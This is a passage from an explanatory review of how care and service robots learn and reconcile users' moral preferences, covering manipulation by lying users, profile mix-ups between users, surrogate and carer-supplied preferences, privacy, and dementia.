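The robot stores each reason as an argument that supports some arguments and attacks others. Some arguments come from the two people, such as "I'm short on time", and some come from the robot's own observations, such as a risk of falling. The two options, repeating the test and not repeating it, are arguments too. Each argument starts with a base score *b* between 0 and 1. The program then calculates its final strength from *E*, the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers:

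$$\text{strength}=\begin{cases}b+(1-b)\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E>0\\[2ex] b-b\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E\le 0\end{cases}$$

Suppose every base score is 0.5. The caregiver wants to repeat the test and gives two reasons: the robot sometimes measures inaccurately, and people deserve a second chance. The care recipient is short of time. *E* for repeating is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a strength of 0.6. Not repeating has a strength of 0.4, so the robot repeats the test.

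The care recipient then loses her balance, which raises the strength of the argument about falling from 0.5 to 0.6. Because this argument attacks repeating, *E* falls to 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Repeating now has a strength of 0.495 against 0.505 for not repeating, so the robot stops repeating tests.

People can also change how much a reason matters. In another example, the caregiver doesn't want to repeat the test because too many patients are waiting, and gives this reason a base score of 0.9. The care recipient wants an accurate result and gives this reason 0.7, so the robot doesn't repeat the test. After some patients cancel, the caregiver lowers their score to 0.6, and the robot repeats the test.

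Civit and colleagues developed the arguments with health professionals and care recipients, but they evaluated the system by calculation. They went through every combination of arguments that could be present, with all base scores at 0.5:

| Conflict | Combinations | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the care recipient wants to repeat | 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Same, without the arguments about falling | 4 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
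| Only the caregiver wants to repeat | 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
| Same, without the arguments about falling | 8,192 | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

Civit and colleagues conclude that the argument about falling makes the robot more cautious. However, the percentages don't predict how often the robot would repeat a test in a clinic. Any of four observations triggers the argument, so it is present in 15 of every 16 combinations, but real patients may show these signs much less often.

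The program can take in a new argument or a changed score without retraining, but in this version somebody has to enter it. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) reports a method that turns one user's ranking of arguments into base scores. Civit also plans a system that would use a language model to interpret users' objections and adjust the scores when they correct the robot. Studies with users are still to come.

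The scores could easily favour one side. Civit and colleagues suggest that a caregiver's arguments about health might deserve higher scores because of the caregiver's expertise, but they warn that this could sacrifice the care recipient's autonomy. Equal scores are also biased, because each extra reason for an option normally strengthens it. Someone who can list four reasons therefore has an advantage over someone who struggles to speak and gives one.

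### What happens when users misreport

Suppose Bob learns how the mall robot works and falsely claims to be in a hurry and to have a health condition. On Alice's ranks, these claims score 3 + 5 = 8, which beats her 7, so Bob gets the robot. Neither lie alone would be enough, because even with his age added he could reach at most 7.

He could also lie about his preferences by giving elderly people a 5 and everyone else a 1. This wouldn't help him take the robot from Alice, because the program uses her ranks to evaluate his request. But if he already had the robot, her child and urgency would score only 2 against his 5, and he would keep it. Reichert and colleagues say their system avoids egoism because each user's ranks apply to everyone equally. That limits Bob's advantage slightly, since he would have to give way to an elderly person who had a child with her. But people can still favour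 themselves by giving high ranks to the groups they belong to.

Reichert and colleagues assume that users mostly cooperate, and the robot checks some claims. For example, it might scan a boarding pass to confirm that someone is about to miss a flight. Users may keep conditions private, but the robot then ignores those conditions, so a man who keeps his crowd anxiety private doesn't get the priority it would have given him.

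The argumentation system is easier to manipulate in one respect, because a false reason can outweigh a safety warning. After the patient lost her balance, the robot decided against more repeats by a margin of 0.01. If the caregiver adds that the patient may be in poor condition, with a base score of 0.5, the strength of repeating rises to 0.57 and the robot repeats the test, whether the caregiver is lying or sincerely believes it. A designer who considers a fall unacceptable should make the risk a hard limit instead of weighing it against other arguments.

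Contradicting a false reason has little effect. In the conflict where only the caregiver wants to repeat, with every argument present, a care recipient's statement that she doesn't feel safe changes the strength of each option by about 0.11. The fact that she hasn't reported very bad physical health, which counts against her statement, changes each strength by only about 0.01. This protects people who are frightened for reasons the robot can't detect, but also people who are making excuses.

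Both groups leave a fuller solution to future work. Civit and colleagues propose a safety layer that would detect manipulation, while Reichert and colleagues suggest estimating the probability that an unverifiable claim is true and adjusting how much the robot trusts each user. If the robot gave less weight to claims it couldn't verify, Bob would gain less by inventing a health condition, but a woman with real pain but no visible symptoms would wait longer.

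## What goes wrong when one user's profile is applied to another?

Bob's lies can mislead a robot that holds the right profile for everyone. A robot can also go wrong when everyone is honest, if it acts on someone else's profile. A care home might move the robot to a new resident without resetting it, or a manufacturer might load an earlier customer's profile to spare a new customer a long questionnaire.

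### Three kinds of transfer

Profile transfer can go in three directions:

- from one task to another, for the same user
- from one user to another
- from many users to a new one

Transfer between tasks is the mildest case, since the profile still belongs to the right person. Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, using a robot that fetches parts for someone building a model aeroplane. The robot saves the builder time if it can predict which part she will want next. Having her build the whole aeroplane first so that the robot could learn her preferences would defeat the purpose, so she does a much shorter task. The robot uses inverse reinforcement learning to work out her weights for features that both tasks share, such as physical effort and whether she can keep using the same part.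 It starts the real assembly with those weights and revises them whenever she does something it didn't predict. If its prediction was far off, it checks whether something else matters to her, such as how much space a part takes up.

The researchers also simulated 20 users with very different preferences. When a user's preferences stayed the same between the two tasks, a robot that began with the weights transferred from the first task predicted 73% of her actions, while one that began with random weights and learned as it went predicted 69%. When the researchers reversed each user's preferences between the tasks, a robot that kept the old weights predicted 62% of actions, and one that revised them predicted 69%. A robot that revised its weights did not do significantly worse starting from the old weights than from random ones.

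This is encouraging, but errors are unusually easy to detect in assembly work, because the builder reaches for a different part as soon as the robot gets it wrong. A woman who was happy for the robot to ignore her refusal of a sleeping pill may feel differently about her heart medicine, and the robot could apply her old weights for months before anything contradicted them.

Transferring preferences from many users to a new one, as with the cultural averages discussed earlier, can mislead a robot about any particular member of the group. When a robot transfers one user's profile to another, it applies all of the first user's moral preferences, including any unusual ones, because they aren't averaged with anyone else's.

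### Two swaps

Suppose the mall robot is holding a lift for Alice, with room for one more, and a man with a heart condition and a father with a toddler are both waiting. The man goes first under the ranks that Reichert and colleagues give Alice, by 5 to 4, but the father goes first under Bob's, by 5 to 3. If the robot has loaded Bob's profile by mistake, it takes the father and leaves the man behind, contrary to Alice's preferences.

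The mix-up would be easy to miss. The profiles rank six groups of people, which makes fifteen pairs that could compete for the robot's help. Alice and Bob agree on five pairs and disagree on five, and on the other five one of them ranks the two groups equally. In their dispute over the bathroom and the pharmacy, both profiles favoured Alice, so swapping them would have made no difference. Someone who tested the robot on a few such cases would conclude that it had the right profile.

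The pill case lets us put a number on the damage. If the robot serves user *u* with user *v*'s profile, her regret (the value she loses as a result) is

$$\text{regret}(u\mid v)=R_u(a_u)-R_u(a_v)$$

where *a<sub>u</sub>* is the best act according to her own profile, *a<sub>v</sub>* is the best act according to the other profile, and *R<sub>u</sub>* scores both acts with her own weights. With the scores from the earlier example, in which A cares more about autonomy and B more about wellbeing, the results are:

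| User | Profile in use | What the robot does | Worth to the user | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's | Leaves her alone | 0.52 | 0 |
| A | B's | Tells the nurse | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| B | B's | Tells the nurse | 0.32 | 0 |
| B | A's | Leaves her alone | −0.12 | 0.44 |

The same mistake is almost twice as bad for A as for B. If *w* is a user's weight for autonomy and 1 − *w* her weight for wellbeing, telling the nurse scores 1.4 − 3.2*w* higher than leaving the user alone. The best act therefore changes at *w* = 0.4375. A's weight of 0.7 is nearly twice as far from that point as B's weight of 0.3, and the loss from choosing the wrong act is proportional to that distance.

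Two profiles can differ widely and still do no harm when swapped. Users with autonomy weights of 0.5 and 0.9 both want to be left alone, so either profile works for both users. Users with weights of 0.42 and 0.46 want opposite things, but neither would lose more than 0.08 from a swap. In this model, a user loses at most 3.2 times the gap between her own weight and the borrowed one, which is a good reason to borrow from a similar user.

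The direction of the harm also affects which default is safer. If the robot has no information about the user, leaving her alone does less harm on average unless more than about two-thirds of users resemble B.

These figures depend on the designer's scores for each act, and comparing A's loss with B's assumes that a unit of value matters equally to both. Each user's weights add up to 1 by convention, so a user who cares strongly about both values would get the same total as one who hardly cares about either, though a wrong decision would upset the first far more.

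### What mismatches have cost in experiments

*How to be Helpful?* (Mangin, Roncone and Scassellati, 2022) measured how much a mismatch hurts a robot's performance in 6,000 simulated interactions. The robot helps someone assemble a small table, and some users want it to hold the parts steady while they drive in the screws. The researchers varied the probability that a user wanted this from 0 to 1. They compared a robot that always held the parts, one that never did, and one that began unsure and learned from objections. Each fixed robot did best only with users who matched it, and its performance fell quickly as users' wishes became less predictable. The learning robot beat both in most conditions.

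That experiment was about help with furniture assembly, and its scoring partly determined the result. The robot earned 10 points whenever it honoured a user's preference about holding parts, so one that ignored the preference was bound to score worse. The live trial with four people is more revealing. In one condition, participants were told to prefer that the robot not hold anything. The robot learned to stop holding parts, and assembly took an average of 747 seconds, compared with 649 when it held them. Judged by speed alone, the wrong profile would have looked better. A care home that judged its robot only by how many pills residents took would make the same mistake about user A.

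Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, used records from real people, though the task was only to sort news articles into 15 categories. A language model received six items from a user's history to help it. Sometimes the researchers swapped in another user's history:

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
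| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None (a model trained to work without one) | 77.1% |

Using another user's history was worse than using none. The user's own history raised the score by 2.3 points, while a random user's lowered it by 7.9. On these figures, a system that might have a random user's profile should ignore it unless it is more than three-quarters sure that the profile belongs to the current user. If the wrong profile would come from a similar user, being a little over a third sure is enough.

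Much of the damage came from differences in subject matter rather than personal habits. A random user's history was usually about other subjects, and category labels alone, without the articles' text, reproduced 86% of the gap between the user's own history and a random one. When Romanova and colleagues built false histories from other people's articles but matched the categories and wording closely, the gap shrank to 0.9 points. For users the model hadn't seen in training, the user's own history beat a similar user's by 0.65 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A moral profile could fail for the same reason. If the previous resident took only painkillers, her profile may be useless for decisions about insulin, even if she and the new resident had the same values.

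*Beyond Recall* (2026) found a similar gradient with written descriptions of how particular people tend to behave. The right description raised a language model's score for representing a person by 0.35, and a randomly chosen person's description raised it by 0.15. A description of someone from as distant a culture and period as possible lowered it by 0.25, though the score rose slightly for five of the 13 people because the wrong description happened to fit them.

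By contrast, *PRIME* (2025) replaced users' profiles with those of other people at several levels of similarity and found that accuracy fell most when the other person was similar. The model made little use of very different profiles because they had little bearing on the question, but similar profiles led it to apply the wrong preferences with confidence.

The pattern a care robot would follow may depend on how it stores the profile. A weighted sum applies its weights to every decision, whether or not they are relevant, so a distant profile should do the most harm. Donati and colleagues' stored dispositions behave more like *PRIME*. If nothing stored resembles the new situation, the program can do nothing, but a near match from the wrong person will lead it to act.

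### Is there a test with moral choices?

None of those experiments involved moral decisions. Nobody seems to have run the obvious test, which is to have a robot serve a real person using someone else's moral profile and then ask that person what they thought of it.

Ramanayake and Nallur's medication simulation comes closest to showing what happens when one user's profile is applied to another. The simulated resident behaves identically in every run, snoozing and acknowledging the reminder until the robot resets its timer, so the differences in how the robot treats her come from the character it was given. The simulation can't measure how much this harms her, because she has no opinion about being reported.

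In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, two models of the same person agreed only slightly more often than models of two different people. As a rough estimate, this suggests that for choices about strangers, using another user's profile would add little to the error already in one's own. People may differ much more about choices that affect themselves.

Medicine has better evidence on that point, because relatives often have to decide for patients who can't. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, nearly all of them matters of life and death, and their surrogates separately tried to predict the answers. According to a systematic review cited in *Prediction of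 life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates are right about 68% of the time. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time.

Discussing a patient's wishes beforehand may not make surrogates much more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such conversations mostly just make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were more accurate.

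The patients in these studies were responding to imagined illnesses, so even their own answers might have changed if they had become ill. But the surrogates knew the patients and were trying to think as they would, advantages that a robot running on a previous resident's profile lacks.

### Borrowing from people who answer alike

Starting from nothing with each user isn't a good solution either, because the robot would have to question them at length or learn from its mistakes. Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have the same problem with new customers. They usually solve it with collaborative filtering, which predicts that you will like what people with similar ratings liked.

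Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, applied this to robots. They used ratings of how appropriate it would be for a robot to do various things in various scenes. In its basic form, their method predicts the rating that person *u* would give act *a* in scene *i* as

$$\hat{y}_{u,i,a}=\sum_k p_{u,k}\,q_{i,k}\,r_{a,k}+b_u+b_i+b$$

The program learns a short list of numbers for each person (*p*), each scene (*q*) and each act (*r*). It multiplies these lists position by position and adds the results. The *b* terms are offsets, so *b<sub>u</sub>*, for example, is high for someone who rates everything generously.

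The refused pill fits this equation. If the two positions stand for autonomy and wellbeing, *p* is (0.3, 0.7) for user B and *r* is (1, −0.6) for respecting the refusal. For an ordinary pill, *q* is (1, 1), and without the offsets the prediction is −0.12, as before. For a vitamin, *q* is (1, 0.25) and the prediction is about 0.20. StARS finds the lists that best fit the ratings instead of having someone write them down, and a position in a list needn't correspond to anything with a name. A new resident whose first few answers resemble those of people who hate being reported will get a list like theirs, which the program uses to predict the answers she hasn't given.

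Ozbey and colleagues tested the method on two sets of ratings. In the first, 444 people each rated about 21 simulated living-room scenes for acts such as vacuuming, serving food and starting a conversation. The best model that ignored who was rating had a correlation of 0.31 with the real ratings. Adding the personal lists raised the correlation to 0.57, and the share of variation explained from about 10% to 32%. The second set covered how a robot should move around people, and had only 12 raters with over 700 ratings each. There, the best correlation rose only from 0.92 to 0.94, because the scene alone already predicted most of the ratings.

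They also trained the models on smaller and smaller fractions of the ratings. Accuracy rose fastest when ratings were scarce and levelled off as more were added, so a few answers from each person provide much of the improvement.

There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. First, Ozbey and colleagues split the data by rating rather than by person, so the people in the test had usually contributed to the training too. The results therefore describe users who have already given a few answers rather than new users. Second, some of the improvement may come from the offsets. Learning that someone rates generously makes predictions more accurate, but it raises the predicted rating of every act by the same amount, so it never changes which act the robot picks. The researchers didn't measure this effect separately. Third, the ratings were about manners, and a person can forgive a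 robot more easily for vacuuming during a party than for telling her daughter that she missed a pill.

Matching users by their answers seems better than matching them by age or nationality. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) summarised what people cared about in short written descriptions, and found that these contained more information about their judgements than demographic facts did. Groups based on the descriptions also explained disagreements better than groups based on the most useful demographic fact.

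The result from *PRIME* suggests taking care over which answers are used to judge whether users are similar. Two women who agree about painkillers, politeness and the volume of the television may disagree about who should hear about their health. A robot that decides whether to report a refusal should match users on questions about privacy and refusal, even if this leaves fewer matches.

### Using a borrowed profile gently

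A robot can also limit the damage by treating a borrowed profile as a first guess. In the update formula used earlier for group averages, the first guess can count as much as four of the user's answers or as much as sixteen, and a stranger's profile should get the smaller weight. Nemlekar and colleagues use a related method. When a prediction fails, their program computes new weights that fit both the user's actions so far and the next actions it had predicted. The old weights therefore keep some influence, which shrinks as the task goes on.

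Some acts are too serious to base on a first guess, and the robot can use the regret figures to decide when to check with the user. Suppose, as before, that the annoyance of being asked counts as 0.1. If the borrowed profile favours telling the nurse, a mistake would cause a regret of 0.84, so the robot should ask unless it is at least 88% sure that the profile fits. If the profile favours leaving her alone, a mistake would cause a regret of 0.44, and 77% is enough. These thresholds would be further apart if they took into account that the robot can still tell the nurse an hour later but can't take back what it has told her.

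In *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems*, Huang, Doğan and Gunes (2026) propose that a robot rely on nearly universal preferences and those of similar users in its first meetings with someone, then rely more on that person's own record as it grows. This order is sensible, but they haven't tested it on a robot.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

All of these methods rely on the user to correct the robot, and she often can't. If the robot doesn't tell the nurse when user B would have wanted it to, nothing visible happens. If it tells the nurse about user A, user A may never find out that it was the robot.

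Some robots make this worse by treating silence as approval. In the table-building experiment, the robot became more confident that a person wanted it to hold the parts each time it held them and the person didn't object. That is reasonable when the person is working next to the robot and can see what it does. In the pill case, the robot would become more confident that the user approved of reports she didn't know about. It should learn only from acts that she knows about and could have objected to. It could also show her a short weekly list of the decisions it made for her, starting with those that another common profile would have changed.

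Even users who notice the mismatch may not object. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, argue that a robot's physical presence makes its personalised behaviour harder to ignore, and that people may interpret this behaviour as intentional or caring. A user might therefore accept decisions based on a stranger's profile because the robot seems to know her. The evidence that physical presence increases trust is mixed. Two of the studies they review found that people trusted a robot no more than a virtual character or a smart speaker, but patients in a healthcare setting trusted a robot more than a tablet and followed its instructions more readily.

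Stereotyping is one mistake that can go unnoticed. Andriella and colleagues point out that a system designed to suit everybody tends to assume an average user and to reproduce any bias in its data. When someone doesn't fit, the system can treat her differences as noise. Matching users by their answers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a woman with unusual views will still be matched with the most similar users available, even if their views are very different from hers. The robot should therefore track how close the match is and ask more questions when it is poor.

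### Two people, one robot

In a shared home, a robot can mix up profiles without anyone transferring them. If A and B are married and the robot can't always identify the speaker, it may record both women's answers in one profile. Averaging their weights gives 0.5 for autonomy and 0.5 for wellbeing. Even with these equal weights, the robot respects every refusal, so A gets exactly what she wants and B loses 0.44 each time. Once about two-thirds of the answers come from B, the robot starts reporting both of them, and A loses 0.84 each time.

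A few answers from the wrong user may be harmless. Romanova and colleagues found that replacing one or two of the six items in a user's history with someone else's changed accuracy by at most about half a percentage point, while replacing all six with a random user's lowered it by ten percentage points.

Reichert and colleagues avoid mixing users' profiles by running a separate copy of the profile-management software for each user and switching copies when the robot changes from one user's perspective to another's. That works in a mall where customers register through an app. At home, the robot would have to recognise each person by voice or face and, when the match is uncertain, ask who is speaking before saving an answer.

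### When a carer fills in the profile

If a user is too ill or confused to answer questions, the natural solution is to ask whoever looks after her. The resulting profile may well reflect the caregiver's values instead of the user's.

This can happen in good faith. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. But in another study, cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative*, 78% of surrogates, who were mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's wellbeing than on what the patient would have preferred.

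Carers and patients also want different things from care. In *Evaluation of Patient and Care Partner Values when Considering Dementia Treatment Outcomes*, 154 carers and 47 people with dementia divided 100 points among six possible benefits of treatment. Carers, who have to deal with patients' agitation and combativeness, gave more points than patients did to reducing them. A robot that used carers' weights would be quicker to calm a patient, and slower to find out why she was upset, than one that used the patient's own.

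The gap can be wide on particular treatments. *Depression of Family Caregivers Is Associated with Disagreements on Life-Sustaining Preferences* studied 84 people with dementia and their family carers. Fewer than half of the patients had disclosed a preference about any given treatment. Among those who had, the carer disagreed with 48% about tube feeding and 60% about mechanical ventilation, though these figures are rough because each comes from only about 30 to 40 pairs. Depressed carers were more likely to disagree with the patient about resuscitation and ventilation, so a profile filled in by a carer could reflect the carer's mental state at the time.

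In *Somebody That I Used to Know*, Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021) describe a woman from their earlier interviews who had dementia, diabetes and cancer. She felt ill and wanted to eat nothing but ice lollies, more than ten a day. They made her happy, but they upset her stomach and her blood sugar. Carers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her, so that the carer wouldn't have to. This would spare an overworked carer an argument, but the robot would be enforcing the carer's view, and the woman might reasonably suppose that it was following a medical rule.

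A simple precaution is to label every entry in a profile with the person who supplied it. The robot could then give the user's own answers priority over her carer's, and treat the carer's entries as guesses to check with her when she is able to respond. Families may resist this. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* interviewed 26 experienced surrogates about software that would predict what a patient wanted. Most supported the idea, but a major theme was that the surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine treatment decisions.

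### Who else could read the profile

A moral profile is more revealing than a list of favourite films. It might include which relatives a woman hides her health from, how much monitoring she will tolerate, and whose feelings she puts before her own. This information would be very useful to someone who wanted to manipulate her. If her profile gives a lot of weight to her daughter's peace of mind, a sales pitch about how much her daughter worries will probably work. Kubota and colleagues warn that the robot's manufacturer may make such a pitch. They imagine a robot that asks its user, who has dementia, to buy a meal kit sponsored by the robot's company. The robot then asks for a credit card number, and the user provides it.

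The simplest protection is to delete the profile after each use, as the mall robot does. A care robot can't do that because it has to remember its user to be useful. But its owner can delete the profile when the robot moves to someone else, which would also prevent the accidental swap described at the start of this section.

Matching users by their answers makes privacy harder to protect because it pools many people's answers. Huang and colleagues recommend two techniques from recommender systems. In federated learning, each robot trains on its own user's data and sends back only changes to the shared model. This is safer than collecting everyone's answers in one place, but the changes can still reveal something about the user. Unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a model that has already been trained on them. Without it, a user's answers would continue to affect how robots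 treat other people after she withdrew.

### A user who becomes someone else

Even a user's own profile can stop fitting them if they have dementia. Kubota and colleagues point out that most methods for learning preferences assume that people's preferences and abilities stay the same. In people with dementia, both change over the years, and sometimes within a day. Many become more confused, anxious and agitated towards evening, which is known as sundowning, so a profile that the robot learned in the morning may fit them badly by then.

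A robot that averages all of its user's answers will be slow to adapt when her preferences change. If she gave 40 consistent answers before she became ill, it would take 40 equally strong answers in the other direction to cancel them. The usual remedy is to give recent answers more weight, but here that gradually replaces the wishes she formed when she could think them through with whatever she says on her worst evenings. Suppose she asked, while she was well, that nobody tell her son if she became ill, and now she asks for him every night. It isn't obvious which of those is her real preference, but discounting old answers would eventually favour the newer one without anyone having considered the question.

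Kubota and colleagues recommend ongoing consent, in which the robot asks for permission again at intervals, in a form that suits the stage of her illness. She can withdraw consent at any time, in words or by showing distress. They also cite a proposal to combine three sources of consent: the person herself while she is competent, instructions she wrote in advance, and a relative who decides for her. They expect people to want robots to put health and safety ahead of autonomy, as human carers are often expected to, but think the best solution would be subtler. If the robot refuses her an ice lolly, for example, it could explain why or offer something else she likes.

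None of this works if the robot overwrites a single profile. It would do better to keep a dated record of what she wanted while she had capacity and a separate record of what she seems to want now. It can act when the two agree, but if they conflict about something serious, it should show both to someone who knows her and let that person decide.
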